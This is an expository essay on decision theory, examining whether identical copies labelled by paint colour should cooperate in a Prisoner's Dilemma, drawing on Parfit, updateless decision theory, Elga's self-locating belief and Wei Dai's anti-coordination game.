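"Favour my own colour" is directly collectively self-defeating in the token trade. Each copy aims to get as much as it can for the copy of its own colour, but each gets $100 if both follow the rule and $200 if neither does. The game fits the pattern Parfit describes, in which each person can either give himself the lesser of two benefits or give the other person the greater one. Here a player can keep a token worth $100 to itself or give it to the other player, for whom it is worth $200.

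The rule isn't individually self-defeating by Parfit's definition, because the red copy gets $100 more by defecting, whatever the blue copy does. The rule is agent-relative in Parfit's terms, because it gives different agents different aims. If both copies wanted the red copy to win, that aim would be agent-neutral. Parfit argues that a theory with common aims can't be directly self-defeating. If the agents' acts together produce the best outcome by the theory's standard, none of them could have improved on it by acting differently, so all of them have successfully followed the theory. Two copies that both wanted red to win would get that outcome by following the rule, but the rule is a problem for selfish agents because they don't share that aim.

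Parfit doesn't think that collective self-defeat refutes a theory of individual rationality. He imagines cooperators telling self-interested people, "We do better even in self-interested terms." The self-interested can answer that each cooperator does worse for himself than he could have done, and is better off only because the others were just as foolish. The self-interest theory is about how each individual should act, so a bad result for the group doesn't mean that it fails in its own terms. A copy that favours its own colour could give the same defence.

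The defence is weaker for copies than for strangers because it assumes that each cooperator could have done better by defecting while the other still cooperated. Two colour-symmetric copies can't produce that outcome. If the red copy defects, so does the blue one, and the red copy gets $100 instead of $200. Parfit's definition of individual self-defeat doesn't apply here, because it covers only what an agent causes, and the red copy doesn't cause the blue copy's choice. If we instead consider what follows from the red copy's decision, as in UDT, favouring its own colour makes the red copy worse off. Someone who agrees with Lewis that only causes matter will reject this change to the definition and keep defecting.

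Parfit adds that, under the self-interest theory, people choosing a code of conduct for everyone should vote against the theory itself. A UDT agent in a mirror match is in a similar position, because the policy it chooses applies to its copy as well as itself.

### Rules that match colours

"Cooperate if the other player has my colour" depends on whether the two colours match, whereas "cooperate if I am blue" depends only on the player's own colour. Under the matching rule, a red copy and a blue copy both defect and get $100 each, while two red copies both cooperate and get $200 each. The reverse rule, "cooperate if the other player has a different colour", gives $200 each in the red-blue pair and $100 each in the red-red pair. This rule and its reverse are both colour-symmetric, since exchanging red and blue doesn't change whether two colours match. Under either one, both copies always make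 the same choice, so one can't get $300 while the other gets nothing.

Rules of this kind make sense when a visible mark, often called a tag, carries information about how its bearer will behave. Biologists speak of "green beards", after Richard Dawkins's imagined gene that gives its carriers green beards and makes them help anyone else who has one. The beard is useful because it shows that the other animal probably carries the helping gene. Paint in a mirror match carries no such information, because each copy already knows that the other runs the same program, and the organiser's choice of colours doesn't depend on what that program is. A copy that defects because the colours differ ignores what it knows about the program and gives up $100.

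Tags also fail when players can display them without behaving accordingly. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld recalled a tournament from about 2014 in which many programs checked whether their opponent's code contained a particular word. He thought the winning program had contained such words and defected anyway. Filan described a later tournament in which many entrants cooperated with any program containing a string that meant "I will cooperate with you". He thought this didn't quite make sense as a strategy, but was better than nothing for short programs that couldn't analyse their opponents properly.

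The strictest matching rule is "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect". Two programs that follow it will cooperate if they are identical, but Oesterheld pointed out that one extra space in either program is enough to stop them. LaVictoire et al. (2014) likewise note that earlier ways of achieving cooperation between programs that read each other's code needed identical or nearly identical agents. If the comparison included colour, red and blue copies would defect against each other, so it would have to ignore colour for them to cooperate.

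### Whether the copies are still copies

One can object that the painted copies are no longer in a mirror match once they look at themselves, because they then have different inputs. On this view, the red copy is playing against a very similar agent and no longer has a guarantee that the blue copy will match its choice.

The objection is right that the copies aren't guaranteed to act the same, which is why the proof has to assume that the procedure is colour-symmetric. But the objection doesn't show that they will act differently. That depends on whether the paint affects how they decide.

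In *Notes on can you control the past*, Soares distinguishes an agent from its decision algorithm. A person can let everything about themselves affect a decision, including the wind on their face and their latest thoughts, or they can reduce the problem to a simple, abstract one and decide that. He imagines a predictor who can't work out what you will draw on a whiteboard but can easily work out whether you will take one box or two in Newcomb's problem, because the drawing depends on countless details about you while the choice of boxes may depend on very few. If the painted copies both reduce their problem to "I am playing a copy of myself for these payoffs", they give their decision algorithm the same problem, so they remain copies for the purposes of this decision even if they would draw different pictures.

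The red copy might ask why it should ignore its colour when it could take it into account. If it uses its colour to increase its own winnings, the blue copy will do the same, and each will get $100 instead of the $200 each would get if both ignored colour and cooperated. This answer will persuade someone who already accepts that the copies' choices are connected. A CDT agent will say that the blue copy's choice is settled either way, so the answer can't resolve the older argument about whether that connection should matter.

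*Meta-agentic Prisoner's Dilemmas* orders differences between agents by how easily one can "cordon off" the difference from their shared way of deciding. The easiest case is two agents who start out identical and then each learn a different fact that has no wider implications. Each can ask what it would have done if it had learned the other's fact. Agents who process evidence differently, such as a Bayesian who has to coordinate with a frequentist, are a harder case. The hardest would be agents whose ways of deciding differ so deeply that it makes no sense for one to imagine being like the other, though the author doesn't know what such agents would look like. Paint is an easy case, because the red copy can imagine being blue without changing its values, its view of the game or its way of weighing evidence.

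DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, is much more sceptical about connected decisions in general. Two agents may use the same decision theory and still model the problem differently, notice different evidence about each other or approximate ideal reasoning in different ways. We would need a separate argument that their procedures are connected closely enough for one choice to determine the other. DiGiovanni adds that agents may have an incentive to break the connection, because an agent gains by demanding more if it can make its choice independent of its opponent's and is confident that the opponent will give way.

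His main concern is bargaining between agents with different histories and priors, in games like Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. His objection is strong in that setting but weaker for two copies that differ only in paint, because they share their model of the problem and their way of approximating ideal reasoning. The incentive is also different in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where a red copy that uses its colour to break the connection gains only if the blue copy still cooperates. The blue copy has the same incentive and means, and if both defect, each gets $100.

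DiGiovanni's objection does apply to copies whose colours lead them to reason differently. For example, the red copy might recall an old argument for defecting that the blue copy never thinks of. Suppose such differences make the copies choose differently one time in ten, and that each agent treats its own choice as evidence of the other's. The expected payoff is then 0.9 × $200 = $180 for cooperating and 0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $300 = $120 for defecting. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff as long as the copies choose differently less than a quarter of the time, which is the 75% threshold from Lewis's calculation. Paint would have to disturb their reasoning a great deal to make them differ more often than that.

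## Why a symmetric prior counts against the colour strategy

Two copies act alike if their decision procedure treats the colours alike, but a procedure with a built-in preference for red falls outside that proof. The defender's other reply in 2014, that a copy equally likely to get either colour has no reason to favour red, doesn't depend on the proof. Equal probabilities alone don't get us to that conclusion. The full argument needs four premises:

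1. Before it saw its colour, each copy was equally likely to be the red one or the blue one.
2. Both copies run the same policy.
3. The right way to judge a policy is by its expected payoff under the prior, even once a copy has seen its colour.
4. Two cooperators collect more between them than a defector and a cooperator do, so 2R exceeds T + S.

If all four are true, neither colour strategy is the best policy for a mirror match.

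### The four policies compared

Suppose an agent considers "cooperate if blue, defect if red" before it knows its colour. It is equally likely to be the red copy, which gets $300, or the blue copy, which gets nothing, so its expected payoff is $150. The expected payoffs of the other policies are calculated the same way.

| Policy both copies follow | Payoff if red | Payoff if blue | Expected payoff |
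|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Always defect | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Cooperate if blue, defect if red | $300 | $0 | $150 |
| Cooperate if red, defect if blue | $0 | $300 | $150 |

The even spacing comes from the tokens' payoffs. Giving a token away costs the giver $100 and brings the other player $200. An agent equally likely to be the giver or the recipient gains $50 on average. So "always defect" is worth $100, and each colour on which the policy gives adds $50. Randomising can't do better than always giving, because giving with probability 0.7 when red, for example, adds only $35.

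In any Prisoner's Dilemma, a colour strategy has an expected payoff of (T + S)/2 under a symmetric prior, and "always cooperate" pays R, so cooperating is better exactly when 2R exceeds T + S. In the token trade, 2R is $400 and T + S is $300. In Hofstadter's tournament, where the payoffs were $5, $3, $1 and $0, 2R is $6 and T + S is $5. The definition of a Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't guarantee this condition. If T were $500 in the token trade and the other payoffs stayed the same, the game would still be a Prisoner's Dilemma, but a colour strategy would be worth $250 against $200 for cooperating, and by the same argument it would be the better choice.

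The premise that both copies run the same policy is easier to defend when they choose it from the prior than when each uses its own colour to choose. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* depicts both UDT players' actions as downstream of what UDT outputs "in the given situation". If the situation includes the colour, the red and blue copies are in different situations and might choose different policies. But an agent that chooses from the prior doesn't use its own colour to choose, so both copies start from the same information and arrive at the same policy, even if their procedure breaks ties in favour of red. They use their colours only afterwards, to look up their actions in the policy.

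### Whether each copy was equally likely to be red

The prior is easiest to justify if the organiser tosses a fair coin to decide which copy to paint red. The agent's beliefs about which copy it is then make no difference. If it is 90% sure of being the copy in the left-hand room, its probability of being red is 0.9 × ½ + 0.1 × ½, which is still one half. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a LessWrong post, also takes the one half in a similar calculation from a fair coin, which somebody reports having tossed and which had that probability of landing either way before the toss.

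Suppose instead that the organiser always paints the original red and the duplicate blue. Without a coin toss, the probability of being red equals the probability of being the original. Both copies remember the original's whole life, and until they open their eyes nothing in their experience distinguishes them.

The philosopher Adam Elga discusses this kind of ignorance in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). Dr. Evil, safe in his moon base, receives a truthful message that someone has put a duplicate of him in a replica of the base and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. The duplicate receives the same message. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should consider himself equally likely to be the duplicate or Dr. Evil, and should surrender to avoid the risk of torture.

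Elga's general principle is that an agent should give equal probability to any two subjectively indistinguishable predicaments in the same possible world. Without the restriction to one world, the principle would require everyone to put even odds on being a brain in a vat. Once a copy has seen red paint on itself, its predicament is no longer subjectively indistinguishable from the blue copy's, and it can be sure that it is red. The principle therefore supports the symmetric prior before the copies look at their paint, but gives no reason to keep using it afterwards.

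Elga argues for the principle with a case about a man named Al. Researchers duplicate Al overnight and also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. The toss has no effect on the duplication. In the morning, Al and his duplicate wake in indistinguishable states, and each wonders who he is and how the coin landed. Elga makes three claims about the probability Al should give to heads:

- It should be 10%.
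- It should still be 10% if Al learns that he is Al, because the toss had nothing to do with who is who.
- It should still be 10% if he learns only that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

The last two claims compare "heads and Al" first with "tails and Al" and then with "tails and duplicate". Since heads has a 10% probability in both comparisons, the two tails possibilities are equally likely, at 45% each. "Heads and Al" is one ninth as likely as "tails and Al", or 5%, which leaves 5% for "heads and duplicate". Al therefore has an even chance of being the duplicate.

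Most of the dispute is about the last claim, which Elga supports with a variation. If the coin lands heads, the researchers let Al wake and put the duplicate into a coma. If it lands tails, they do the reverse. Whoever wakes knows that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. But Al knew before going to sleep that somebody would wake in this state whichever way the coin fell. Elga says the person who wakes has therefore learned nothing about the coin, and should still give heads a probability of 10%. If he trusted his memories of being Al, he would have to conclude that the coin had landed heads, though this was unlikely, and the duplicate would conclude the same when it had landed tails.

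Elga isn't entirely comfortable with the result, because it means the fate of the Earth might depend on a race to create brains. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his base with hundreds of brains in the same state as his own, each to be tortured if it surrendered. His enemies could have answered with thousands more.

In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) accepts that an agent should treat the two predicaments alike but denies that this requires a probability of exactly one half. He distinguishes risk from uncertainty. We have good reason to assign a particular probability to a roulette outcome, which is a case of risk, but not to a claim about the price of copper in twenty years, which is a case of uncertainty. He would represent uncertainty with a range of probabilities. An agent could then treat the two predicaments alike by giving each the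 range from 0.4 to 0.6, or the range from 0 to 1.

Weatherson thinks the coma case turns a risk into an uncertainty. Suppose Jane knows that Mack chose his horse in a six-horse race by rolling a fair die, and she knows nothing about the horses. When she hears that Mack has won, she learns that the die landed on 2 if and only if horse 2 won. Her probability that it landed on 2, which was one sixth, becomes as vague as her opinion of that horse. When Al wakes, he likewise learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. He has no reason to move from 10% in either direction, but Weatherson denies that this is a reason to stay there.

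If the prior is a range, cooperating may not be better than the colour strategy at every probability in it. Cooperating pays $200 whatever the probability, while the policy "cooperate if blue, defect if red" has an expected payoff of $300 times the probability of being red. With a range from 0.4 to 0.6, that is between $120 and $180, so cooperating is still better throughout. With a range from 0.2 to 0.8, it is between $60 and $240, so the colour strategy is better at some probabilities. But the opposite colour strategy has the same range, and the two payoffs always add up to $300, so a probability that raises one lowers the other. An agent that treats the colours alike therefore has no reason to favour either one. If it judges policies by their worst expected payoff in the range, it will cooperate. Weatherson's objection thus weakens the case against the colour strategy without reversing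 it, and it doesn't affect the version in which the organiser tosses a coin.

His other objections matter less here. One is that indifference among infinitely many duplicates violates a standard axiom of probability, because each serial number would get probability zero but the probabilities should add up to one. This can't happen with two copies. Another involves a thousand duplicates in cells whose colours change gradually from green through blue, red and yellow and back to green. If neighbouring cells look the same, repeated use of Elga's principle implies that a woman who can see green walls should think she is as likely to be in the red cell as in the green one. Weatherson thinks a small change to the definition of similarity would fix this, and in any case no chain of similar-looking cells connects a red copy to a blue one.

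### How skewed the prior would have to be

Let p be the probability, before looking, of having the colour that the colour strategy tells to defect. The strategy then has an expected payoff of pT + (1 − p)S, and it beats "always cooperate" when

p > (R − S)/(T − S).

In the token trade, the threshold is 200/300, or two thirds. The colour strategy is worth $180 at p = 0.6 and $210 at p = 0.7. With Hofstadter's payoffs, the threshold is 60%. The threshold is above one half exactly when 2R exceeds T + S, so the comparison under a symmetric prior is a special case of comparing p with the threshold.

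The figure of two thirds comes from the token payoffs. If the red copy gives, it loses $100 and the blue copy gains $200. An agent that expects to be red with probability p should therefore want the red copy to give unless p is above two thirds, where being red is more than twice as likely as being blue.

UDT doesn't rule out such a prior. In a discussion of *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010), its author, cousin_it, remarks that the theory can run on top of any prior. UDT's recommendation for the painted copies therefore depends on a number that UDT doesn't supply, and the question is what could justify a figure above two thirds when every pair contains one copy of each colour.

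Copies that are all confident of being red will overestimate how much the colour strategy earns them. Suppose the organiser runs a thousand mirror matches, and every copy is 90% sure before it looks that it will be red. If all of them follow "cooperate if blue, defect if red", they expect $270 each. But only half of them are red, so they average $150, less than the $200 they would have averaged by all cooperating. The average is $150 whatever prior the copies share, because half of them are always blue.

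A red copy might claim a prior that favours red and allow the blue copy one that favours blue, so that the average is right. But the two copies would then have different information when they chose their policies, so they might not choose the same one. Each would choose the colour strategy that favours itself, and both would defect.

If an agent wrote down its policy before anyone copied it, as in the earlier case, it could reasonably assign probability 1 to being red, which is well above the threshold. In a mirror match, though, both instances choose after the copying.

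Unequal numbers could also skew the prior, as in Elga's race to create brains. Suppose the organiser makes three red copies and one blue copy, plays each red copy's move against the blue copy's single move, and pays the blue copy for one of those games. On Elga's principle, each copy has a 75% chance of being red before it looks. The colour strategy is worth $225, and the agent should follow it. But colour is no longer a mere label. It fails the exchange test, because swapping red and blue produces a different game, with three blue copies and one red one.

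### Why a copy that sees red should still use its prior

A copy that sees that it is red knows it won't be the one that gets $0. If it still assumes that both copies will follow whatever policy it picks, it now expects $300 from "cooperate if blue, defect if red" and only $200 from "always cooperate". So someone who accepts the symmetric prior can still ask why the red copy should keep using it after seeing its colour.

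In most decisions, an agent chooses the same acts whether it plans ahead or decides on the spot. It will take an umbrella in rain and leave it in sunshine either way, because what it does in the rain doesn't affect how things go in the sunshine. In the mirror match, though, the instruction for one colour affects the payoff for the other. Telling the red copy to defect earns the agent an extra $100 if it turns out to be red and loses it $200 if it turns out to be blue. An agent that plans ahead takes both amounts into account, but one that has already seen it is red counts only the gain.

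*Counterfactual Mugging* (Vladimir Nesov, 2009) gives a stark example of this conflict. Omega, a perfectly reliable and honest predictor, tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay after tails. You hadn't heard of the game before the toss and will never meet Omega again.

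Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and refusing is worth nothing. If you had known about the game in advance, you would have wanted to bind yourself to pay, for example by signing a contract that fined you $1,000 for refusing. But the coin has already landed tails, and paying now brings no benefit.

According to LessWrong's *Counterfactual mugging*, UDT recommends paying and CDT recommends refusing. Evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it indicates as well as by what it causes, also recommends refusing. Someone can therefore favour cooperating with a copy, because each one's choice is evidence about the other's, and still think it foolish to pay for the sake of an outcome that didn't happen.

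Readers of Nesov's post gave several reasons to pay. One imagined Omega saying that it would have given you $10,000 if it hadn't predicted that you would refuse to pay. Anyone would then wish they were the sort of person who pays, and being that sort of person means paying when asked. Another described a friend who spends $100 on one of the last two lottery tickets for you while you are out. One of the two tickets wins $10,000, but yours loses, and the friend asks you for the $100. Most who replied thought you owed it, though some pointed out that you also have a friendship to protect.

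On the other side, one reader objected that Omega has already tossed the coin, so paying can't raise anyone's chance of getting $10,000. Another invented a rival predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. If you might meet either one, paying is the better policy only if the chance of meeting No-mega is below about a third. The standard reply was that Omega exists by stipulation, while nobody has particular reason to expect No-mega. This is fair, but the case for paying still depends on which situations the prior includes and how likely it makes them, just as the case against the colour strategy depends on p. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky has argued that most people would agree to pay if they imagined living in a world where Omega often asks such questions.

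The usual reason for sticking to the prior is to avoid conflicting with oneself over time. LessWrong's *updateless decision theory* illustrates the problem with people who discount distant rewards so that the relative value of two rewards changes as both get closer, which would explain why some people snooze their alarms. An agent that re-evaluates its policies after seeing its colour has a similar problem. Before looking, it prefers "always cooperate" to either colour strategy by $50. It can predict that after looking it will prefer one of the colour strategies by $100, and that its twin will prefer the other. If both copies act on their new preferences, each gets $100, so both would have been glad to bind themselves before looking. Whether agents that choose by the prior would keep doing so is a separate research question. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch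 results for several versions of updateless decision theory about when an agent that maximises expected utility preserves its own properties over time.

The mirror match is a much easier case than the mugging. The person who pays Omega ends up $100 poorer, and the one who would have gained never exists. The red copy that cooperates ends up with $200, because the blue copy is real and cooperates too. A symmetric version of the mugging is closer to the mirror match. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, then pays $10,000 if you would also have paid after the other result. People who always pay are certain to end up with $9,900, while people who always refuse get nothing.

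But this doesn't settle the original mugging. In the symmetric version, you might pay because you expect to reason the same way after heads as after tails, even if you don't care about the result that didn't happen. A copy in a mirror match also has two separate reasons to cooperate. First, if its procedure treats the colours alike, it can expect its twin to make the same choice, so it can compare $200 with $100 even after seeing its colour. Second, the prior supports cooperating even if the procedure treats the colours differently, provided the copy is willing to set aside what it has seen.

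Some defenders of UDT describe this as more than self-restraint. In *Another attempt to explain UDT*, cousin_it writes that "You're all your copies at once", at least until you learn which one you are. In the mugging, a UDT agent ignores which branch it is in. It gives each possible world a fixed weight and considers what its decision would lead to in all of them. When a reader objected that you have by then learned how the coin landed, cousin_it replied that two places in the example depend logically on your current state. On this view, the red copy isn't sacrificing for another agent when it considers the blue one. But a copy that cares only about its own money may reply that it is in the red room and will be paid there.

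### Selfish agents and the pair's total

A symmetric prior gives an agent an equal chance of being the red or the blue copy, so a policy's expected payoff is half the pair's total. That total is $400 if both cooperate, $300 under either colour strategy and $200 if both defect. A selfish agent that chooses by this prior therefore acts exactly like one that wants to maximise the pair's total. A skewed prior would make it act as if it valued one copy's money more than the other's. At the two-thirds threshold, a dollar for the red copy counts as much as two for the blue one.

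Such an agent may no longer be selfish. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai, who first proposed UDT, lists three ways to design a selfish agent. The agent could value only its own perceptions. It could have fixed values that include a detailed description of the individual it should care about. Or its values could change as it learns, so that it starts out caring about everyone and, with each observation, stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

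Agents built on the first or third design refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, so they would want to change themselves if they could foresee the problem. The third design most closely resembles what happens when the copies see their paint. Before looking, the agent cares about both copies. Once one copy sees red and the other sees blue, each stops caring about the other.

An agent that notices this pattern could make its present values permanent. If it does so before it looks, it will go on caring about both copies, but if it waits until it has seen red, it will permanently want the red copy to win. Dai says that a human might instead regard the change of values as a mistake and want to undo it. But somebody who undid every such change, back to before the first observation, would no longer be selfish. Dai doesn't decide between these options, and concludes that selfishness may be as philosophically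 difficult as altruism.

The comments on his post include a case in which an egoist is about to be copied. One of the copies will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist has an even chance of becoming either copy, so it expects half a unit if the chooser keeps the pleasure and one unit if the chooser gives it away. It therefore wants the chooser to give it away. After the copying, the chooser is an egoist and will take the one unit for itself. In the token trade, each copy faces the same choice, between $100 for itself and $200 for its twin.

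*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) adapts UDT to problems in which an agent doesn't know which of several observers it is. Armstrong compares selfish copies to two nationalists who both believe in "my country right or wrong" but live in different countries. The copies describe their preferences in the same words, "everything to me", but disagree about which outcomes are better.

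This weakens the appeal to consistency over time. Armstrong accepts that an agent can commit itself to a future decision, except when its future self will have different preferences, as with selfish copies. He therefore needs another principle for them. If two situations allow the same combinations of linked decisions and give each agent the same utility from each combination, then agents who know this should decide alike in both. A selfish copy faces the same expected payoffs, up to a constant factor, as a copy that values the total, so it should make the same choice. Armstrong admits that a causal decision theorist could object to this principle, and suggests treating it as a deal that all selfish agents would like everyone to follow.

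His theory also explains when agents may treat their decisions as linked. A linking is a restriction on which combinations of decisions the agents can reach, and it is self-confirming if believing it leads the agents to make it true. Suppose both players in a Prisoner's Dilemma believe that they will choose the same action. Each compares $200 for cooperating with $100 for defecting, so both cooperate and the belief is true. If they believe that they will choose opposite actions, each compares $0 for cooperating with $300 for defecting, so both defect and the belief is false. An anthropic decision theory agent adopts self-confirming linkings with any agent that would do the same. It rejects the reversed correspondence that troubled the search for isomorphisms, in which one copy's "cooperate" matches the other's "defect", because two selfish copies that relied on it would both defect and make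 it false.

Armstrong finds that even the meaning of "selfish" can change an agent's decisions. In his main example, experimenters toss a fair coin and create one agent if it lands heads and two identical agents if it lands tails. They offer each agent a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. An agent that values the total winnings of all the copies will pay up to two thirds of a pound, because after tails there are two copies to profit. An agent that values their average winnings will pay up to half a pound. Selfish agents will pay up to two thirds if they identify with a particular body, but only up to half if they identify with whoever has their psychology, because they then also care about the single agent created after heads when it has a different body.

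This complication does not arise with painted copies, because there are always two of them. The total is therefore twice the average under every policy, so agents that use either measure prefer to cooperate whatever their colour, as do selfish agents of either kind. Armstrong himself thinks the coupon example shows that selfishness is not a stable concept, since agents that could change their definition of it would have a motive to do so.

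A critic can answer that this only changes the agent's values. The red copy wanted money for itself. If it gives up $100 so that its twin can have $200, it is behaving as an altruist would, and calling its reasoning "updateless" doesn't make that behaviour selfish. An earlier agent that cared about both copies may have had good reasons to want this, but the red copy doesn't share that agent's aims, and it isn't obvious why it should carry out the plan.

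This objection is strongest when only one copy has a choice. A selfish copy that passes two units of pleasure to its twin ends up with nothing and knows it. Its only reason to give is that it would once have wanted to be an agent that does this, and a copy that no longer cares about its twin can consistently reject that reason. In a mirror match, both copies give and both receive, so the red copy gets $200 by following the plan. If both copies drop the plan because they have seen their colours, each gets $100. A selfish red copy would most like to drop the plan while its twin keeps to it, but its twin has the same values, prior and excuse for dropping it.

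## Games in which copies do better by using their labels

In an anti-coordination game, the players do best by choosing different actions, so two copies that always act alike do badly. Wei Dai used a game of this kind to test UDT. Omega, the reliable predictor from counterfactual mugging, copies an agent and shows one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy then chooses A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing otherwise.

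The numbers are labels, like the paint, because swapping them changes no payoff. Copies that use their numbers can win every time. Without the numbers, this would be the penny anti-correlation game, in which copies always lose if they make a definite choice and win half the time if each flips an independent coin, for an expected $5 each here.

| Policy both copies follow | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Payoff to each |
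|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | A | A | $0 |
| Always B | B | B | $0 |
| A if 1, B if 2 | A | B | $10 |
| B if 1, A if 2 | B | A | $10 |

### Choosing one output or a whole policy

According to LessWrong's entry on updateless decision theory, Dai himself noticed that the first version, UDT1, can miss both winning policies. UDT1 chooses an output only for the input it has received. Let S be the program that both copies run. Copy 1 has to choose S(1), but its winnings also depend on S(2), so it needs to know what choosing S(1) = A would imply about S(2).

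Dai considered both possibilities for what S(1) = A implies about S(2). Suppose it implies S(2) = A. By symmetry, S(1) = B implies S(2) = B, so copy 1 expects $0 whichever letter it chooses. Now suppose S(1) = A implies S(2) = B. By symmetry, S(1) = B implies S(2) = A, so copy 1 expects $10 either way and might as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so both get nothing. In Armstrong's terms, the second linking is not self-confirming, because copies that believe it both choose A, which makes it false.

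Dai's corrected version, UDT1.1, chooses a whole policy. Without using its number, each copy works out what would happen if both copies followed each of the four policies, and picks one with the best result. It then looks up the action that policy assigns to its number. If both copies pick "A if 1, B if 2", copy 1 chooses A, copy 2 chooses B, and each gets $10. The UDT agent that compared four policies for the painted copies used UDT1.1.

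Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, give a general reason for choosing whole policies. An agent that compares policies can always choose the policy of doing whatever looks best after each observation, but an agent that decides only after observing can't always follow the best policy. The drawback is that, with two actions, the number of policies to compare doubles with each extra label. Ten labels give 1,024 policies, and thirty give more than a billion.

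### Why the copies need a tie-break

Two policies tie at $10 in Dai's game. If copy 1 picks "A if 1, B if 2" while copy 2 picks "B if 1, A if 2", both choose A and get nothing. If each copy picks one of the two policies at random, each expects $5, the same as if they had ignored their numbers and tossed coins. So both copies must break the tie in the same way. They can take the first policy in any fixed order, such as the alphabetical order of the policies' descriptions, as long as neither copy uses its own number to apply it.

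Copies whose procedure treats the two numbers alike always choose the same letter and lose, because the proof that colour-symmetric copies act alike applies to numbers too. A tie-break that puts "A if 1" ahead of "A if 2" works because it treats the numbers differently.

In the discussion of the forum post *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, one reader thought that the tie-break is what distinguishes UDT1.1 from UDT1. The post's author replied that every decision theory needs some rule for ties, and proposed a version of Dai's game in which both copies prefer one of the winning outcomes. Suppose "A if 1, B if 2" pays each copy $11 and the reverse pays $10. UDT1.1 picks the $11 policy without needing a tie-break. According to the author, UDT1 still can't find that policy, because S(1) = A doesn't by itself determine how much copy 1 wins.

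The author's other example has only one equilibrium. An experimenter tells each of two players which of two numbered buttons to press, and may give them different instructions. Each player gets $500 if both obey, $100 if only one does, and nothing if neither does. The reader couldn't see why anyone would need UDT1.1 for this, since a player should obey unless doing so somehow makes the other less likely to obey.

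The author was thinking of a UDT1 agent that acts only on what it can prove. When told to press button 1, such an agent looks for a proof that it will get a particular sum if everyone given that instruction complies. It finds none, because the sum may also depend on someone who was told to press button 2. The author acknowledged that an agent reasoning with probabilities might do better. On this account, Dai's game requires an agent to choose a whole policy, because its payoff depends on what it would do after several different observations, and to have a tie-break, because several policies are equally good.

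### The dispute over the tie-break

Tyrrell McAllister, who had written up UDT1 formally, argued that UDT1 could already win Dai's game. UDT1 relies on a component called "mathematical intuition", which estimates how likely each course of events is if the program gives a particular output. Dai hadn't explained how this component works, and McAllister wrote one for this game. It makes copy 1 certain that copy 2 will choose B whatever copy 1 does, and makes copy 2 certain that copy 1 will choose A. Copy 1 therefore chooses A and copy 2 chooses B, so both predictions are correct.

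Vladimir Nesov called this cheating because, he said, McAllister had chosen the winning outputs first and then built an intuition that "magically" contained them. The same method could make an agent choose correctly in any problem, or choose the worst option every time.

McAllister then looked for conditions that don't mention the right answer. He required each copy to predict with certainty what will follow from each output. Its prediction for the output it gives must be true, and its prediction for the other output must match what would happen if someone changed that one output and nothing else. He worked through the cases and found that every intuition meeting these conditions wins Dai's game. There are two such intuitions, one for each winning policy, and he suggested that the agent's builder could choose between them by alphabetical order.

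Nesov still objected. He saw no reason for the agent to be certain of either prediction, since even its builder couldn't say which was right. He thought mathematical intuition should be a general method for working out what is likely from a description of the problem, and that it shouldn't be chosen by criteria specific to one game. He allowed that such a method might slightly favour one answer, which might be enough to decide the game.

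McAllister's conditions do not guarantee the best outcome in every game. They require each copy to hold the other's output fixed and choose its best reply, so the outcomes they allow are the game's Nash equilibria in which neither copy randomises. Dai's game has two of these, and the copies win in both. Suppose instead that numbered copies get $100 each if both choose A, $200 each if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. The conditions then allow both copies to choose A, because neither gains by changing alone. In the token trade, a copy that held its twin's choice fixed and counted only its own winnings would defect. McAllister suspected that other problems would need "something far more subtle" than his last condition.

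The tie-break in UDT1.1 is easier to defend against Nesov's objection. The agent can use the same alphabetical rule in every game and applies it only after finding the best policies, so the rule contains no hidden knowledge of the answer. The rule is arbitrary, but the copies only need to share it.

Readers of Dai's post offered their own solutions. Mitchell Porter noticed that he had paired A with 1 and B with 2 without trying, guessed that his copy would find the same pairing natural, and chose A. Dai replied that his post already contained a method for finding the right choice. He was asking instead whether an agent could find that choice just by considering the logical connections between its own instances, and he thought it couldn't.

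Dai also asked McAllister whether his approach extended to agents that are identical except in their preferences. In Dai's example, two such agents choose C or D and can't randomise. If they choose the same option, they get nothing. If they choose differently, the one that chose D gets 5 and the one that chose C gets 4. Dai saw no principled way to decide who gets the 5, and thought the agents would have to rely on something like how their wires happened to be arranged.

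Nesov agreed that the game is easy from the point of view of a single agent that hasn't yet observed anything, because its decision controls both copies. He found it far from clear how a copy that has seen one number could control a copy that has seen the other. Yet he expected some solution from the point of view of a copy that has seen its number too, since people can pose the same problem for two agents that have nothing in common.

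The single-agent view also works in Dai's second game if the players are copies with a symmetric prior. Either policy that uses the labels then gives each copy an expected payoff of 4.5, and the copies use a shared tie-break to choose between the two. But the copy that ends up with 4 will wish they had chosen the other policy. Neither copy has reason to wish this when both get $10.

### A Prisoner's Dilemma in which colours pay

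The same conflict is sharper in a Prisoner's Dilemma where the reward for defecting alone is large enough. Suppose again that T in the token trade is $500 instead of $300, so 2R no longer exceeds T + S.

Copies that ignore their colours can gain a little by tossing coins. If each independently cooperates with probability q, each expects

200q² + 500q(1 − q) + 100(1 − q)² = 100 + 300q − 200q² dollars.

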